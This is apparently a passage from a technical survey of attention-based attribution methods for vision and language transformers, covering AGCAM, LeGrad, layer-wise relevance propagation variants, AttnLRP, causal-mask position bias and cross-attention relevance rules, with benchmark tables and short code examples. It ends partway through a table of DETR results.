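**AGCAM.** In *Attention Guided CAM*, Leem and Seo (2024) aim to remove the bright spots that softmax can create on plain backgrounds. Their method takes the gradient for the CLS row in every layer, but follows it back only through the residual connections and MLPs, so it ignores how later attention would change. It clips the gradient, multiplies it by the sigmoid of the pre-softmax attention scores, and sums over heads and layers. For scores of 4, 0 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, while the sigmoid gives 0.98, 0.5 and 0.5.

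The sigmoid gives a smoother map, but the map can change even when the model does not. Adding the same constant to every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged but changes the sigmoid. Leem and Seo also assume that softmax and sigmoid change at about the same rate, so that one gradient can replace the other. But for a score of 0 and an average ViT-Base attention weight of 0.005, softmax changes only about 0.02 times as fast as sigmoid.

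Leem and Seo compared the three methods on ImageNet pictures with boxes around the objects:

| | Rollout | 2020 method | AGCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the box (IoU) | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Precision | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Recall | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Gap between the two removal curves | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The last row shows faithfulness, where higher is better, and AGCAM's lead there is much smaller than in overlap. The overlap scores depend heavily on the cutoff. Leem and Seo kept everything above 0.5 after min-max scaling, so one very bright patch can push the rest of an object below the cutoff. That would explain the 2020 method's high precision and low recall. When Chefer and colleagues instead cut each map at its mean, on pictures with outlined objects, the 2020 method scored 62% and rollout 55%.

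In LeGrad, Bousselham and colleagues drop the attention weights and use only the gradients. At each layer, they average the token vectors, pass the average through the classifier, and take the gradient of the resulting class score with respect to that layer's attention. They clip its negative values to zero, average over heads and receiving tokens, and then average across layers. A link with little attention can therefore rank as high as one with a lot, if strengthening either would raise the class score equally. The map shows where more attention would raise the score, which is different from what contributed to it.

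The intermediate scores are also unusual because the model never applies its classifier to those layers, but they did improve the results. In a ViT-Large, using a separate score for each layer instead of the final score lowered the area from 19.95 to 15.23 when the most relevant regions were removed first.

In the same removal test, Bousselham and colleagues compared methods on four sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. These are the areas for removing the most relevant regions first, so lower is better:

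| Model | Rollout | Raw attention | 2021 rule | LeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 23.03 | 20.23 | 18.66 | 15.06 |
| ViT-L/14 | 29.46 | 23.49 | 20.67 | 15.98 |
| ViT-H/14 | 32.91 | 29.25 | 26.17 | 19.30 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 48.72 | 31.25 | 29.21 | 21.33 |

LeGrad led the 2021 rule on every model, with the widest gaps on the largest two. TextSpan, which uses no gradients, came close to LeGrad throughout. Rollout did worse than raw attention on all four models. On the largest, removing the patches that rollout ranked lowest hurt accuracy more than removing those it ranked highest. Its area was only 38.44 when the lowest-ranked patches were removed first. The earlier results on deep networks and sinks make this failure less surprising, but the 2021 rule, which also multiplies the layers, did not fail in this way.

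Bousselham and colleagues argue that LeGrad filters out sinks because their gradients are small. The supplement makes the same claim about registers, but this is hard to reconcile with the evidence that the global output of large DINOv2 models depends mainly on registers. A register's gradient could also be small because of saturation.

LeGrad processed 96 pictures per second on a ViT-Base, compared with 21 for the 2021 rule, because it adds the layers instead of multiplying them. The methods differ in these main choices:

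| Method | Gradient with respect to | Multiplied by | Clipping | Joining layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | CLS row of the last layer, averaged per head | Attention | After adding the heads | Last layer only |
| 2021 rule | Every attention weight | Attention | Before averaging the heads | Product |
| Gradient attention rollout | Every attention weight | Attention | After averaging the heads | Product, rows normalized |
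| AGCAM | CLS rows, along residual connections and MLPs | Sigmoid of the scores | Gradient only | Sum |
| LeGrad | Every attention weight, with one class score per layer | Nothing | Gradient only | Mean |
| BiCAM | CLS output of each head | Values and softened attention | None | Sum of the last two thirds |

In *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers*, Sula (2026) extends the same principle beyond attention weights to features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's vectors as combinations of a few learned features. On three faithfulness measures, Sula reports improvements of 2% to 43% over the 2021 rule, depending on the measure and dataset.

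## Propagating relevance backward through the whole network

Gradient-weighted attention still needs a rule for combining the layers, and its scores have no natural unit. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues proposed in 2015 for image classifiers, is meant to avoid both problems. It divides the class score among the inputs of the last operation, then divides each share among the inputs of the operation before, and so on back to the tokens or even the pixels. The shares should add up to the class score at every stage, a property called conservation. If a model gives "boat" a score of 10, a patch with a relevance of 2 accounts for a fifth of that score.

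### The basic rule

Suppose a layer computes each output z_i as the sum of x_j w_ji over its inputs, plus a bias b_i. LRP divides the relevance of z_i among the inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{x_j w_{ji}}{z_i + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_i)}\,R_i.$$

The small number ε prevents division by zero. An activation function with one input and one output passes its relevance on unchanged.

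An output with inputs 3 and 2, weights 2 and −1, and no bias receives contributions of 6 and −2, so its value is 4. If this output is the class score, these contributions are the relevances of the two inputs. The second is negative because that input lowered the score. With a bias of 1, the output is 5, but the inputs still get 6 and −2. The remaining 1 belongs to the bias, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that LRP does not pass this share on. Relevance is therefore conserved only up to the biases and ε.

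For a linear layer, the rule gives the same result as multiplying each input by the gradient of the score. In the example, the gradients are 2 and −1, and the products with the inputs are again 6 and −2. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) uses this equivalence to find the operations in a transformer where gradient times input does not conserve relevance.

### What breaks in a transformer

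When attention multiplies values, both factors depend on the input. If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the output is 2. Applying the rule to each factor separately assigns 2 to the weight and another 2 to the value, for a total of 4, twice the output. Chefer and colleagues prove that the total doubles in this way for any product of two input-dependent matrices.

Propagating relevance back through a residual connection conserves the total, but the two branches can receive very large scores of opposite sign. In Chefer and colleagues' example, one branch carries e^a and the other carries 1 − e^a, which sum to 1. With a = 10 and a relevance of 1 to divide, the branches get about 22,026 and −22,025. A small relative error in either branch can then exceed the whole class score.

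Normalization causes almost the opposite problem. LayerNorm, the usual normalization step, divides a centred vector by its standard deviation, so making the vector 1% longer hardly changes the output. The gradient along the vector is therefore close to zero, and gradient times input loses nearly all the relevance. Ali and colleagues derive the exact loss:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \Big(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\Big)\sum_i R(y_i).$$

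With a variance of 1 and the common setting ε = 10⁻⁶, only a millionth of the relevance remains. A ViT normalizes again just before the classifier, and no residual connection bypasses this step, so the whole score is affected.

Softmax adds another error, because the attention weights also change with the input. Ali and colleagues show that gradient times input gains or loses relevance whenever the tokens' attention scores are correlated with their vectors. They are likely to be correlated, because the model computes the scores from those vectors.

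### Relevance, gradients and a rollout product

The first attempts avoided some of these problems by stopping the propagation early. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita and colleagues propagated relevance only as far as the heads they wanted to rank. A map based on this idea, which later papers call partial LRP, shows only the relevance of the last layer's attention matrix.

Chefer and colleagues' method, published in 2020 and presented at the CVPR conference in 2021, propagates relevance through all the layers. It starts with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class. In layers with learned weights, it keeps only positive contributions, so in the example with contributions of 6 and −2, the first input would get all the relevance.

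When a residual connection or matrix product combines two computed quantities, the method applies the basic rule to both and then rescales the results. Each quantity gets a share of the total in proportion to the absolute value of its summed relevance. In a matrix product, the two sums are equal, so each factor gets half. In the example with e^a, the branches also get about half each, which removes the huge scores. But the rescaling changes the second branch's relevance from −22,025 to about +0.5, so although the total is correct, the branch now appears to support the class.

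The relevance of each attention weight then takes the place of the weight itself in a formula much like the 2021 rule. If R_l^(h) is the relevance of head h's attention matrix in layer l, the final matrix C is

$$\bar A_l = I+\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial A_l^{(h)}}\odot R_l^{(h)}\Big)^{+}, \qquad C=\bar A_L\bar A_{L-1}\cdots\bar A_1.$$

The map is the CLS row of C. Its scores don't add up to the class score, because the method applies the gradients and the product across layers after computing the conserved quantities. It uses LRP to weight the attention matrices, but relies on a rollout product to reach the input.

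Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object in *AttnLRP* that multiplying relevance by a gradient approximates squared relevance. If the relevance of a weight is roughly the weight times its gradient, multiplying by the gradient again gives the weight times the squared gradient. This exaggerates strong links and can make a link that lowers the class score look positive. The positive-only rule and the rescaling make the actual relevance differ from this approximation, so it is hard to tell how often the sign is reversed.

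### What the layers contributed on ViT-Base

Chefer and colleagues tested the method on ViT-Base using the perturbation test described earlier for the 2021 rule. They also compared the maps with outlines of the objects in 4,276 ImageNet pictures, measuring pixel accuracy, average precision (mAP) and the overlap between the highlighted area and the outline (mIoU). All figures are percentages, and the perturbation scores are for the predicted class.

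| | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 67.84 | 80.24 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 73.54 | 84.76 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 64.44 | 71.60 | 40.82 |
| LRP to the pixels | 41.94 | 43.49 | 51.09 | 55.68 | 32.89 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 76.31 | 84.67 | 57.94 |
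| 2020 method | 17.03 | 54.16 | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 |

The 2020 method was best on all five measures. Standard LRP, carried all the way to the pixels without the new rules, was worst on four. Removing its highest-ranked pixels first had almost the same effect as removing its lowest-ranked pixels first, so the ranking contained very little information. Partial LRP was slightly better than rollout at finding what the prediction depended on, although it uses only one layer's attention matrix.

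The perturbation scores from the ablation study came up earlier. Its full results also cover localization:

| Version of the 2020 method | Most relevant first | Least relevant first | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 17.03 | 54.16 | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 |
| Last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 78.32 | 85.25 | 59.93 |
| A layer near the input only | 27.33 | 37.42 | 60.30 | 73.63 | 39.06 |
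| Attention weights in place of gradients | 18.23 | 52.88 | 77.66 | 85.66 | 59.88 |

Raw attention also uses only the last layer, so comparing it with the second row isolates the effect of the weighting. Weighting that one matrix by relevance and gradients raised the mIoU from 46.37 to 59.93. Including the other 11 layers added only 2 more points. Combining layers therefore accounts for less than half of the gain, as it did on the perturbation tests.

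Combining layers helps somewhat with finding irrelevant pixels, where plain rollout scored 53.10 and the weighted last layer 52.43. Which single layer is used also seems to matter, since the layer near the input did much worse than raw attention from the last layer.

Chefer and colleagues also tested a BERT classifier on movie reviews. They compared the 10 to 80 tokens that each method ranked highest with passages that people had marked as explaining each review's label. The 2020 method matched these passages best at every cutoff. This test measures plausibility, or agreement with human explanations. It favoured partial LRP for a reason unrelated to the model, since the annotators had been asked to mark whole sentences and partial LRP highlighted both positive and negative words in the same sentence. In most of the examples, rollout concentrated on BERT's separator token, a known attention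 sink.

### Holding the attention weights fixed

Ali and colleagues drop rollout's product of attention matrices, which is unnecessary because the backward pass itself carries relevance from layer to layer. When they propagate relevance, they treat the attention weights and the standard deviations in LayerNorm as constants. Attention then becomes a weighted sum with fixed weights and normalization becomes linear, so the basic rule conserves relevance in both.

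In rollout's simplified network, this procedure gives each patch's full contribution, including the class-dependent factor that rollout omits. In the earlier example, the relevance of patches a and b would be in the ratio 0.36 to −0.84. In a real transformer, the backward pass also includes the value and output projections and the MLPs, so a sink with a near-zero value vector gets little relevance through attention.

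The implementation is short because fixing these quantities turns LRP into gradient times input. In PyTorch, `detach` makes the backward pass treat a quantity as a constant without changing the model's output:

```
# attention, in every head
out = softmax(Q @ K.T / sqrt(d)).detach() @ V

# normalization
y = (x - mean(x)) / sqrt(var(x) + eps).detach()

# GELU activation: x times the normal distribution function
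h = x * normal_cdf(x).detach()

# z0: the token vectors that enter the first layer
score[target].backward()
relevance = (z0 * z0.grad).sum(channels)     # one value per token
kept = relevance.sum() / score[target]       # 1 means full conservation
```

According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025), early implementations, including the one by Ali and colleagues, applied LRP rules only in the attention part of each layer and used the ordinary gradient for the activation functions.

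Ali and colleagues tested their rules on text classifiers and on two-layer graph transformers, but not on a ViT. They started with an empty input, added tokens in order of relevance, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where higher is better. The graph datasets included BACE, a set of molecules, and a version of MNIST that represents each handwritten digit as a graph of image regions.

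| | IMDB | SST-2 | BACE | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.624 | 0.324 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.708 | 0.712 | 0.620 | 0.862 |
| Flow | – | 0.711 | 0.637 | – |
| Rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.653 | 0.358 |
| 2021 rule | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.675 | 0.426 |
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.646 | 0.942 |
| LRP, attention fixed | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.645 | 0.942 |
| LRP, LayerNorm fixed | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.702 | 0.947 |
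| LRP, both fixed | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.707 | 0.948 |

On SST-2, rollout beat a random order by 0.05, and LRP beat it by 0.24. Nearly all of LRP's lead over plain gradient times input came from the LayerNorm rule. Holding only the attention weights constant made little difference on these four datasets and slightly lowered the score on two of them.

The MNIST results show that multiplying attention matrices can work poorly even in a shallow model. Last-layer attention scored 0.862, but rollout over the two layers scored 0.358, barely above random. In a second test, which removed the lowest-ranked regions first, rollout changed the model's output more than a random order did.

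### Sending relevance through the softmax

LRP with fixed attention passes relevance only through the values, so it misses a patch's influence on the attention weights. Suppose a patch contains a cue that makes the CLS token attend to a different patch, but the cue's own value vector is zero. Removing the cue would change the prediction, yet LRP gives it no relevance in that layer.

In AttnLRP, Achtibat and colleagues keep the attention weights in the calculation. Each product of a weight and a value sends half its relevance to the weight and half to the value. The half that goes to the weights then passes back through the softmax to the queries and keys. If x_i is an attention score before the softmax and s_i the resulting weight, the rule is

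$$R(x_i) = x_i\Big(R(s_i)-s_i\sum_j R(s_j)\Big).$$

For two tokens with scores of 2 and 0, the softmax weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If a relevance of 1 arrives at the first weight and 0 at the second, the first score gets 2 × (1 − 0.88), or 0.24, and the second gets 0. The remaining 0.76 is lost. Achtibat and colleagues justify this loss by comparing it to a bias, since softmax gives positive weights even when all the scores are zero. The relevances also depend on any constant added to both scores. Adding 1, for example, leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the relevances to 0.36 and −0.12.

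For ViTs, AttnLRP also uses a different rule in the linear layers, because gradients in deep vision models fluctuate sharply and make the maps noisy. The γ rule multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance. With γ = 0.25, the contributions of 6 and −2 in the first example become 7.5 and −2, so a relevance of 4 splits into 5.45 and −1.45, which keeps the total the same but reduces cancellation.

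Achtibat and colleagues measured the area between two perturbation curves, one for removing the least relevant tokens first and one for removing the most relevant first. A larger area is better, and a random ranking should score about zero.

| | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7B, IMDB | LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| 2021 rule | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | – | – |
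| LRP, attention fixed, basic rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| LRP, attention fixed, γ rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP scored almost five times as high as rollout on ViT-Base, but its treatment of attention explains little of this lead. Switching to the γ rule in the linear layers raised the score of LRP with fixed attention from 2.53 to 6.06, and the new attention rules added only 0.13. Without the γ rule, LRP did slightly worse than the simpler 2021 rule. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting γ is crucial for ViTs, so anyone who publishes such a map should state the γ value used.

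On the language model, which used the basic rule throughout, the attention rules mattered more. KernelSHAP was not tested there because it estimates Shapley values by running the model on many altered inputs, which would have taken too much computation. Rollout's negative scores mean that the tokens it ranked lowest mattered more than those it ranked highest.

### A comparison without a single winner

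Arras and colleagues compared several of these methods on subject-verb agreement, the task that Abnar and Zuidema used for rollout and flow. They used each method to explain the difference between the scores for the singular and plural verb in real sentences, then checked how highly it ranked the verb's subject. The measure below is the mean of 1 divided by the subject's rank, so a method that always ranked the subject first would score 1.

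| | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.326 |
| Gradient times input | 0.316 | 0.353 | 0.407 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.366 |
| LRP, attention fixed | 0.637 | 0.706 | 0.533 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.634 | 0.814 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.808 | 0.623 |

A different method came first in each model. AttnLRP had a large lead in Llama but did worse than LRP with fixed attention in GPT-2, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. In BERT-base, the size of the gradient alone did slightly better than either form of LRP. The test assumes that the model relies on the subject, which is plausible for this task but not certain for every sentence.

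ALTI-Logit, a successor to ALTI, is the only method in the table that still multiplies matrices across layers. It first divides the output score among the attention and MLP parts of each layer. It then traces the attention contributions, but not the MLP contributions, back to the input by multiplying matrices that measure how much each token's transformed vector contributes to the layer's output. Its strong result in GPT-2 suggests that multiplying across layers can work well if the matrices contain more than attention weights.

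Arras and colleagues left rollout out of the study because earlier tests had found it inferior and because it isn't tied to a particular output. They also left out the 2020 method because its rescaling enforces conservation artificially and because Achtibat and colleagues had found it numerically unstable.

### Relevance that belongs to positions

The vector that enters a ViT's first layer is the sum of a patch's content and its position embedding. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier methods ignored the position's share of the relevance. If the content contributes 3 to one entry of the vector, the position contributes 1, and the entry has a relevance of 8, the basic rule gives 6 to the content and 2 to the position, so a map that counts only the content omits the 2. Many language models encode position by rotating the queries and keys in every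 layer. For these models, their method collects a separate position share from each layer. It then adds up the positive relevance of content and position for each token.

Bakish and colleagues tested the method on DeiT, a family of vision transformers with the ViT design. AttnLRP was the only earlier method in the comparison. The perturbation scores below are for the predicted class:

| | DeiT-Tiny | DeiT-Small | DeiT-Base |
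|---|---|---|---|
| Least relevant first, AttnLRP (higher is better) | 43.83 | 50.66 | 52.19 |
| Least relevant first, with positions | 50.13 | 53.48 | 54.97 |
| Most relevant first, AttnLRP (lower is better) | 2.80 | 10.51 | 10.78 |
| Most relevant first, with positions | 3.58 | 9.14 | 9.92 |
| mIoU, AttnLRP | 52.85 | 50.00 | 50.10 |
| mIoU, with positions | 55.92 | 51.70 | 51.40 |

In this table, including positions helped in every case except when DeiT-Tiny's most relevant pixels were removed first. When the maps explained the true class instead, AttnLRP did better with this removal order on both DeiT-Tiny and DeiT-Base. It is less clear what can be learned about the picture from the extra relevance. A position embedding is the same for every image, and masking a patch's pixels leaves the embedding in place, so the perturbation test doesn't measure the embedding's effect directly. Discarding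 negative relevance may also explain some of the improvement.

There are no rollout results for these models. With ViT-Base, rollout had an mIoU of 55.42 on the same set of outlined pictures, which is higher than all but one of the values in the table. Because the models differ, this doesn't show that rollout is better at localization, but it is a reason not to assume that the newer methods are better.

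### Conservation as a test of the code

Because LRP follows the network's operations, it also works where attention matrices can't be multiplied. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extends it to models that use windows or merge patches, such as Swin. Merging joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches and multiplies the result by a learned matrix, so a version of the linear-layer rule can divide the relevance among the four. Moving patches in and out of windows only reorders them, so their relevance moves with them.

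In these models, LRP can also fail without raising an error. If one normalization step runs without the special rule, each token's relevance sums to zero from that point on. The map still has a brightest spot, often on the object, so it can pass a localization test. Nishankar and colleagues therefore stop the program if any normalization runs without its rule, and record the ratio of total relevance to the class score, like `kept` in the code above. A value near 0, or several times larger than 1, suggests a missing rule.

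Smaller losses are normal, because biases absorb some relevance and the CLS token's starting vector receives a share that isn't shown in a map of the patches. In Nishankar and colleagues' ablation, LRP with fixed attention kept 0.82 of the relevance, while AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 0.29. Yet the softmax rule localized objects better on ViT-Base, and AttnLRP also had a slightly higher perturbation score in Achtibat and colleagues' test.

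Conserving more relevance doesn't make a map more faithful, because a method that assigned the entire class score to the top-left pixel would conserve it perfectly. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) argues that the individual rules have a related problem. Each replaces an operation with a linear approximation, which can preserve the total but still divide it wrongly when the inputs interact.

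## Adapting the methods to causal, cross-attention and multimodal models

Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout and flow for encoders, where every token can attend to every other. The methods need changes to work on many widely used models that are structured differently. Language models hide later tokens from earlier ones, some image-and-text models keep two separate sets of tokens, and some vision models merge tokens between layers.

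### How a causal mask favours early tokens

A decoder predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so the last row of the rollout matrix takes the place of the CLS row. The causal mask sets every weight on a later token to zero, so token 1 can attend only to itself and token 2 only to tokens 1 and 2.

Suppose that attention is uniform, so that each of three tokens spreads its weight evenly over the tokens it can see:

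$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{last row of } A^2 = \left(\tfrac{11}{18},\ \tfrac{5}{18},\ \tfrac{2}{18}\right).$$

Over two layers, three paths lead from the last position to token 1, two lead to token 2, and one leads to token 3. Token 1 collects ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × ½ + ⅓ × ⅓ = 11/18, even though no position prefers it. Adding the residual connection and more layers changes the last row as follows:

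| Layers | Attention share α | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

In the second row of the table, the residual connection gives the last token the highest score and the middle token the lowest. With 12 layers and the usual α of 0.5, almost all the weight is on token 1.

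In the random walk, a walker that reaches token 1 can never leave. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that, without residual connections and with bounded model weights, all the rollout weight moves to the first token as layers are added. The same happens more slowly when each token can attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens. If every position can attend to the first K tokens, the weight ends up on those K tokens together.

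Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived exact scores for uniform causal attention at any depth. For a long text and H layers without residual connections, the density of the score at relative position x (0 is the start, 1 the end) is

$$\rho_H(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\Big(\ln\frac1x\Big)^{H-1}.$$

With 12 layers, this formula puts more than 99% of the weight on the first 1% of the text. A residual connection adds a separate spike of (1 − α)^H at the last token.

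### Position bias in real decoders

Part of this bias exists in the models too. Chowdhury measured how sensitive the last vector of an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model was to each of 2,048 input tokens. Sensitivity was high at both ends of the input and low in the middle, and the ranking of positions by sensitivity matched the theory's ranking with a correlation of 0.99. The trained model kept this U-shape but also had spikes, some at boundaries between documents.

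Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested how well rollout reproduces the position bias of ten trained language models with 28 to 80 layers. They measured the attention share of each layer from the lengths of its input X, its attention output and their sum X′:

$$\alpha=\frac{\lVert X'\rVert+\lVert \mathrm{Attn}(X)\rVert-\lVert X\rVert}{2\,\lVert X'\rVert}.$$

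This formula accounts for direction, unlike a ratio of lengths. If X has length 10 and the attention output has length 2, the share is 0.17 when they point in the same direction, 0.11 when they are perpendicular, and 0 when they point in opposite directions.

They then compared each version of rollout with the average size of the gradient at each position. The distance below is how far, on average, weight has to move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. It is averaged over 30 combinations of model and dataset.

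| Version of rollout | Distance from measured influence |
|---|---|
| No residual connection | 0.62 |
| α = 0.5 in every layer | 0.60 |
| Measured α | 0.09 |

The one-half rule was almost as inaccurate as omitting the residual connection. In a 36-layer model, the rule puts hardly any weight on paths that stay at the last position.

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) objects that rollout shows only how information is routed inside the model, not how much a token influences the prediction. Herasimchyk and colleagues partly answer this by comparing their profiles with gradients and with the effect of blanking out tokens. But their profiles are averages over many texts, so a good match shows only that rollout with a measured α gets the general effect of position right. It may still miss the important words in a particular text.

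### Correcting for position

Abnar and Zuidema warned that both rollout and flow would favour initial tokens in a decoder. They recommended first normalizing by the receptive field of attention, meaning the tokens each position can attend to, but gave no formula.

Simple corrections don't remove the bias from rollout. In the uniform example, multiplying each row of A by the number of tokens it can attend to makes every allowed weight 1. The last row of the product is then (3, 2, 1), the number of paths to each token. Dividing the original scores by the number of positions that can attend to each token gives 0.20, 0.14 and 0.11, so token 1 still has the highest score.

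A more direct correction is to divide each score by the score the same position gets under uniform causal attention, with the same depth and α. In the example, every token then scores 1. Another possible baseline is the average map over many texts of the same length, which also captures learned attention sinks. Either ratio becomes unstable where the baseline is close to zero, as it is for late tokens in a deep rollout.

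The corrected map shows which tokens received more weight than is usual for their position, whereas the uncorrected map estimates how much weight they received. Early and late tokens have more influence in the measured models, so a correction can hide some of that influence.

For attention flow, Metzger and colleagues propose a principle called positional independence, under which every input token should get a score of c, regardless of position, if every edge in the decoder's network has capacity c. The divisor printed in their paper for the flow doesn't achieve this, because the token's position cancels out of it. With two or more layers, the flow from token m to the position that predicts token n is (n − m)c, so dividing by n − m would satisfy the principle.

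The same divisor works for uniform causal attention without the identity matrix. The flows in the three-token example are 1, ⅔ and ⅓, and dividing them by 3, 2 and 1 gives ⅓ each time. These flows are the same for any number of layers from two up, so flow's position bias doesn't compound as it does in rollout.

Metzger and colleagues found that the first token contributed most to the flow in GPT-2 and in DialogPT, a conversation model, whatever the text. They suggest that DialogPT might benefit from this because it was trained on Reddit, where many comments are very short. But GPT-2 shows the same pattern, and either the causal mask or attention sinks could produce it regardless of the training data.

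They also build a network for encoder-decoder models, such as those used for translation. The last column of encoder nodes connects to every decoder layer, with the cross-attention weights as capacities. (In cross-attention, the queries come from one set of tokens and the keys and values from another.) They tested this on a model that finds truth values to satisfy a logical formula. In "b or (a and not a)", the part in brackets can never be true, and its tokens got much less flow than b. The result was the same when the two parts were swapped, which is encouraging, but this is only one pair of formulas.

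### Rollout on generative models

The *AtMan* paper tested rollout on two decoders: GPT-J, a language model, and MAGMA, which places image tokens before the text in a single sequence. Rollout doesn't use the model's output, so the researchers adapted it by appending the target answer to the prompt and combining attention only from the answer's positions. This requires running the complete text through the model once, because text-generation software usually returns only the newest token's attention row at each step.

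The tests compared the maps with human labels. Precision is the share of a map's total score that falls inside the labelled area. This area was the outline of the named object for images from OpenImages and the answer's location in the passage for the reading test SQuAD.

| | OpenImages | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 43.6 | 23.1 |
| 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues | 58.3 | 72.7 |
| AtMan | 65.5 | 73.7 |

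The objects cover 56% of the image on average, so a map with the same score everywhere would reach a precision of about 56. Rollout did worse than that, and AtMan beat it by less than 10 points. On SQuAD, the answers average 3.4 tokens in passages of about 153, so a uniform map would score around 2. Rollout scored higher, so it carried some information about the text, but far less than the other two methods. Both tests measure how well the maps agree with people's labels, rather than how faithful they are to the model.

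On images, rollout put large artefacts on the last two patches. The researchers suspect the causal mask. Only these patches can attend to nearly all the others, so they may collect information about the whole image that the text tokens then use. The residual connection would keep much of the weight at their positions. A simple preference for early tokens can't explain the artefacts, because these patches come last in the image. Removing the last patch from the map raised the scores but left that part of the image unexplained.

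### Relevance with two sets of tokens

In models such as MAGMA, image and text tokens share one sequence, so the self-attention rules apply as long as they respect the attention mask. Models with cross-attention need additional rules. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed studies from 2020 to early 2024 and found that attention-based explanations were the most common kind for multimodal models. Most of these explanations covered only self-attention, and cross-attention remained hard to interpret.

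The 2021 paper by Chefer and colleagues provides rules for both. For text tokens t and image tokens i, the method keeps four relevance matrices:

| Matrix | What its rows describe | Initial value |
|---|---|---|
| R^tt | What each text token has drawn from the text | Identity |
| R^ii | What each image token has drawn from the image | Identity |
| R^ti | What each text token has drawn from the image | Zeros |
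| R^it | What each image token has drawn from the text | Zeros |

In every layer, Ā is the gradient-weighted attention matrix, clipped and averaged over heads as in the rule for plain encoders. When the tokens of one set s attend to each other, they mix whatever they have already drawn from either set:

$$R^{ss}\leftarrow R^{ss}+\bar A R^{ss}, \qquad R^{sq}\leftarrow R^{sq}+\bar A R^{sq}.$$

When the tokens of s attend to the other set q, the updates are

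$$R^{sq}\leftarrow R^{sq}+(\bar R^{ss})^{\top}\bar A\,\bar R^{qq}, \qquad R^{ss}\leftarrow R^{ss}+\bar A R^{qs}.$$

The bars on R mark a row normalization, which subtracts the identity matrix, divides each row of the remainder by its sum, and adds the identity back. For example, a row (1.02, 0.06) becomes (0.02, 0.06) without the identity, then (0.25, 0.75), and finally (1.25, 0.75). Gradients tend to make the remainder small, and the normalization makes each of its rows sum to 1, equal to the identity's share. This again applies the one-half assumption, now to all the previous self-attention at once. The code needs a special case for rows whose remainder is all zeros, to avoid division by zero.

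The factor on the left of Ā is a heuristic. Cross-attention adds content from q to the tokens of s, so following the paths gives only Ā times the matrix for q. Earlier self-attention within s affects only the queries. The extra factor links a text token to image content that other text tokens collected, if those tokens had already drawn on that text token.

In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder never attends to the decoder, so three matrices are enough:

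```
R_ee = identity(m);  R_dd = identity(k);  R_de = zeros(k, m)

for A in encoder_layers:                  # every A is gradient-weighted
    R_ee = R_ee + A @ R_ee

for A_self, A_cross in decoder_layers:
    R_de = R_de + A_self @ R_de
    R_dd = R_dd + A_self @ R_dd
    R_de = R_de + norm(R_dd).T @ A_cross @ norm(R_ee)
```

### Results on DETR and LXMERT

DETR is an object detector with this structure. Its encoder processes image features, and its decoder has a set of tokens called object queries, each of which can detect one object. Row j of `R_de` is the map for detection j.

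Chefer and colleagues turned these maps into object outlines on 5,000 images from the COCO dataset. They kept the queries with a class probability above 50% and chose a brightness cutoff for each map automatically. All figures are percentages, and higher is better:

| | Average precision | Average precision, large objects | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.3 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
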